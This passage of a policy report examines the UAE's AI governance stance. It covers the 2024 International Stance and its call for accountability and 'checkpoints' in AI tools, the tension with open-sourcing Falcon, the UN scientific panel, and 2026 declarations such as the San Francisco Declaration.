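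At Davos that month, Maryam Al Hammadi, the Secretary-General of the Cabinet, said that AI could inform decisions but that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). This is a stronger commitment than anything in the Charter. How much protection it gives will depend on whether officials have the time and expertise to reject the system's suggestions, since an official who approves fifty amendments in an afternoon is only formally responsible for them.

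### The International Stance

The UAE asks for firmer rules abroad than it has at home. It set out its position in the International Stance, which the Cabinet approved in October 2024. The offices of Al Olama and Omran Sharaf, the Assistant Foreign Minister for Advanced Science and Technology, drafted it together, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE’s stance on AI Policy* (2024). Binghalib was executive director in Al Olama's office, but the announcement doesn't mention him, and it is unknown whether he helped with the drafting.

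The full text, the UAE Government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024), has six principles that spell ACCESS: advancement, collaboration, community, ethics, sustainability and safety. Much of the text is about the UAE's own industry. Under advancement, for example, the UAE promises research centres, funding for start-ups and large computing clusters. The section on community is about fair access to AI. Under sustainability, the UAE acknowledges that data centres use more and more energy, but commits only to taking part in discussions of international standards.

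Three of the UAE's five foreign policy positions on AI are fairly conventional: joining international forums, supporting alliances to govern and develop AI, and using joint research to promote peace. The other two would require other countries and companies to act.

The UAE supports international rules that hold nations accountable for harmful AI tools. The full text refers to tools "intended to harm or destabilize nations", but the ministry's announcement refers to tools that "could cause harm or destabilization". Both wordings would cover a cyber weapon, but the announcement's would also cover a commercial model that criminals had misused, an agent that had damaged another country's systems by accident, and perhaps most powerful AI. The full text is presumably the better guide. Its narrower rule would be hard to apply, because a government accused of building a harmful tool will usually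 say that it was for defence.

The other is the call for transparency and "checkpoints within AI tools", so that governments can check compliance with ethical standards and hold someone accountable for violations. The Stance does not define a checkpoint. It might be a log that an inspector can read, or a point where the software stops until a person approves the next step. Either would help in the chatbot example, because investigators could find out how the passport number got into the reply.

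Checkpoints would be hard to reconcile with another policy in the same document, which praises Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute for making its Falcon model open source. Anyone who can download and modify a model can usually remove a checkpoint from it. Regulators could still require checkpoints in services that companies build on such models, but this would need binding rules in each country, including the UAE.

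Wanting accountability abroad and voluntary principles at home is not necessarily inconsistent. The international rules are aimed at states that build AI to attack others, while the Charter is aimed at ordinary developers and users. A small country also has good reason to want limits on what larger ones can do to it. The gap is harder to defend on checkpoints, because the UAE wants governments to be able to look inside AI tools and enforce standards but has no general law that requires developers at home to let them. It could make its case abroad more convincing by applying such checks to its own ministries' AI agents first.

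Al Olama has since applied the argument about states to weapons. According to Christou's *'Minimise catastrophes'* (2026), he said in October 2026 that the major powers must reach a consensus on regulating AI in destructive systems. This fits his preference for governing uses of AI, since weapons are one such use.

### The UN panel and the 2026 declarations

The AI Strategy 2031 included an early proposal for an intergovernmental panel on AI. The UN created a similar panel several years later. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025). In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres submitted a list of 40 experts for the panel, including Tuka Alhanai from the UAE, as Aletihad's *UAE joins UN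 independent scientific panel on AI* (2026) reported. The General Assembly then appointed her, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly Appoints Dr. Tuka Alhanai to Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The UAE can fairly say that it had a similar idea early, but there is no good evidence that its proposal led to the UN's panel. One important difference is that the UAE proposed an intergovernmental panel, whose members would be governments, while the UN's members are individual experts who are supposed to be independent of governments. Alhanai's appointment therefore gives the panel an expert from the UAE, but should not give the UAE's government a vote.

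Chatham House called the new UN arrangements "mostly powerless" but thought they could set important agendas if the UN ran them well. The panel can inform governments about the evidence, which is valuable when they disagree about the risks. The Stance calls for holding countries accountable for harmful tools, which the panel cannot do.

Al Olama represented the UAE's president at the UN's first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, according to Aletihad's *Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). He mainly asked for access to technology and infrastructure to have priority, Combs reported in *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN* (2026). Many poorer countries would agree. The International Monetary Fund had warned earlier in the year that unequal access to chips, data and infrastructure could widen the gap between economies, The National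 (2026) reported. Giving access priority would also suit the UAE, which is investing heavily in data centres and could sell computing power to countries without their own.

The UAE has also joined at least three international declarations on AI in 2026:

- **New Delhi, February.** The UAE was one of 86 countries to endorse a call for secure and trustworthy AI. It had no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).
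- **Paris, November.** The UAE joined a French-led declaration on protecting children, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Speakers at the Paris Peace Forum said that children must never be exposed to untested AI models.
- **San Francisco, November.** The UAE, the United States and eight other countries agreed to protect sensitive AI technology from misuse and unauthorised transfer, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*.

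The San Francisco Declaration is the narrowest of these and may have the most practical effect. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), it provides for five working groups to coordinate the protection of strategic technologies but imposes no immediate trade restrictions. It also complicates what Al Olama said in Geneva. In July he wanted countries to have better access to AI technology, and in November the UAE promised to help keep some of it out of the wrong hands. A government can want both, but the working groups will have to decide which countries and companies to trust. Their decisions matter a lot to the UAE, because it buys its most advanced chips from American companies.
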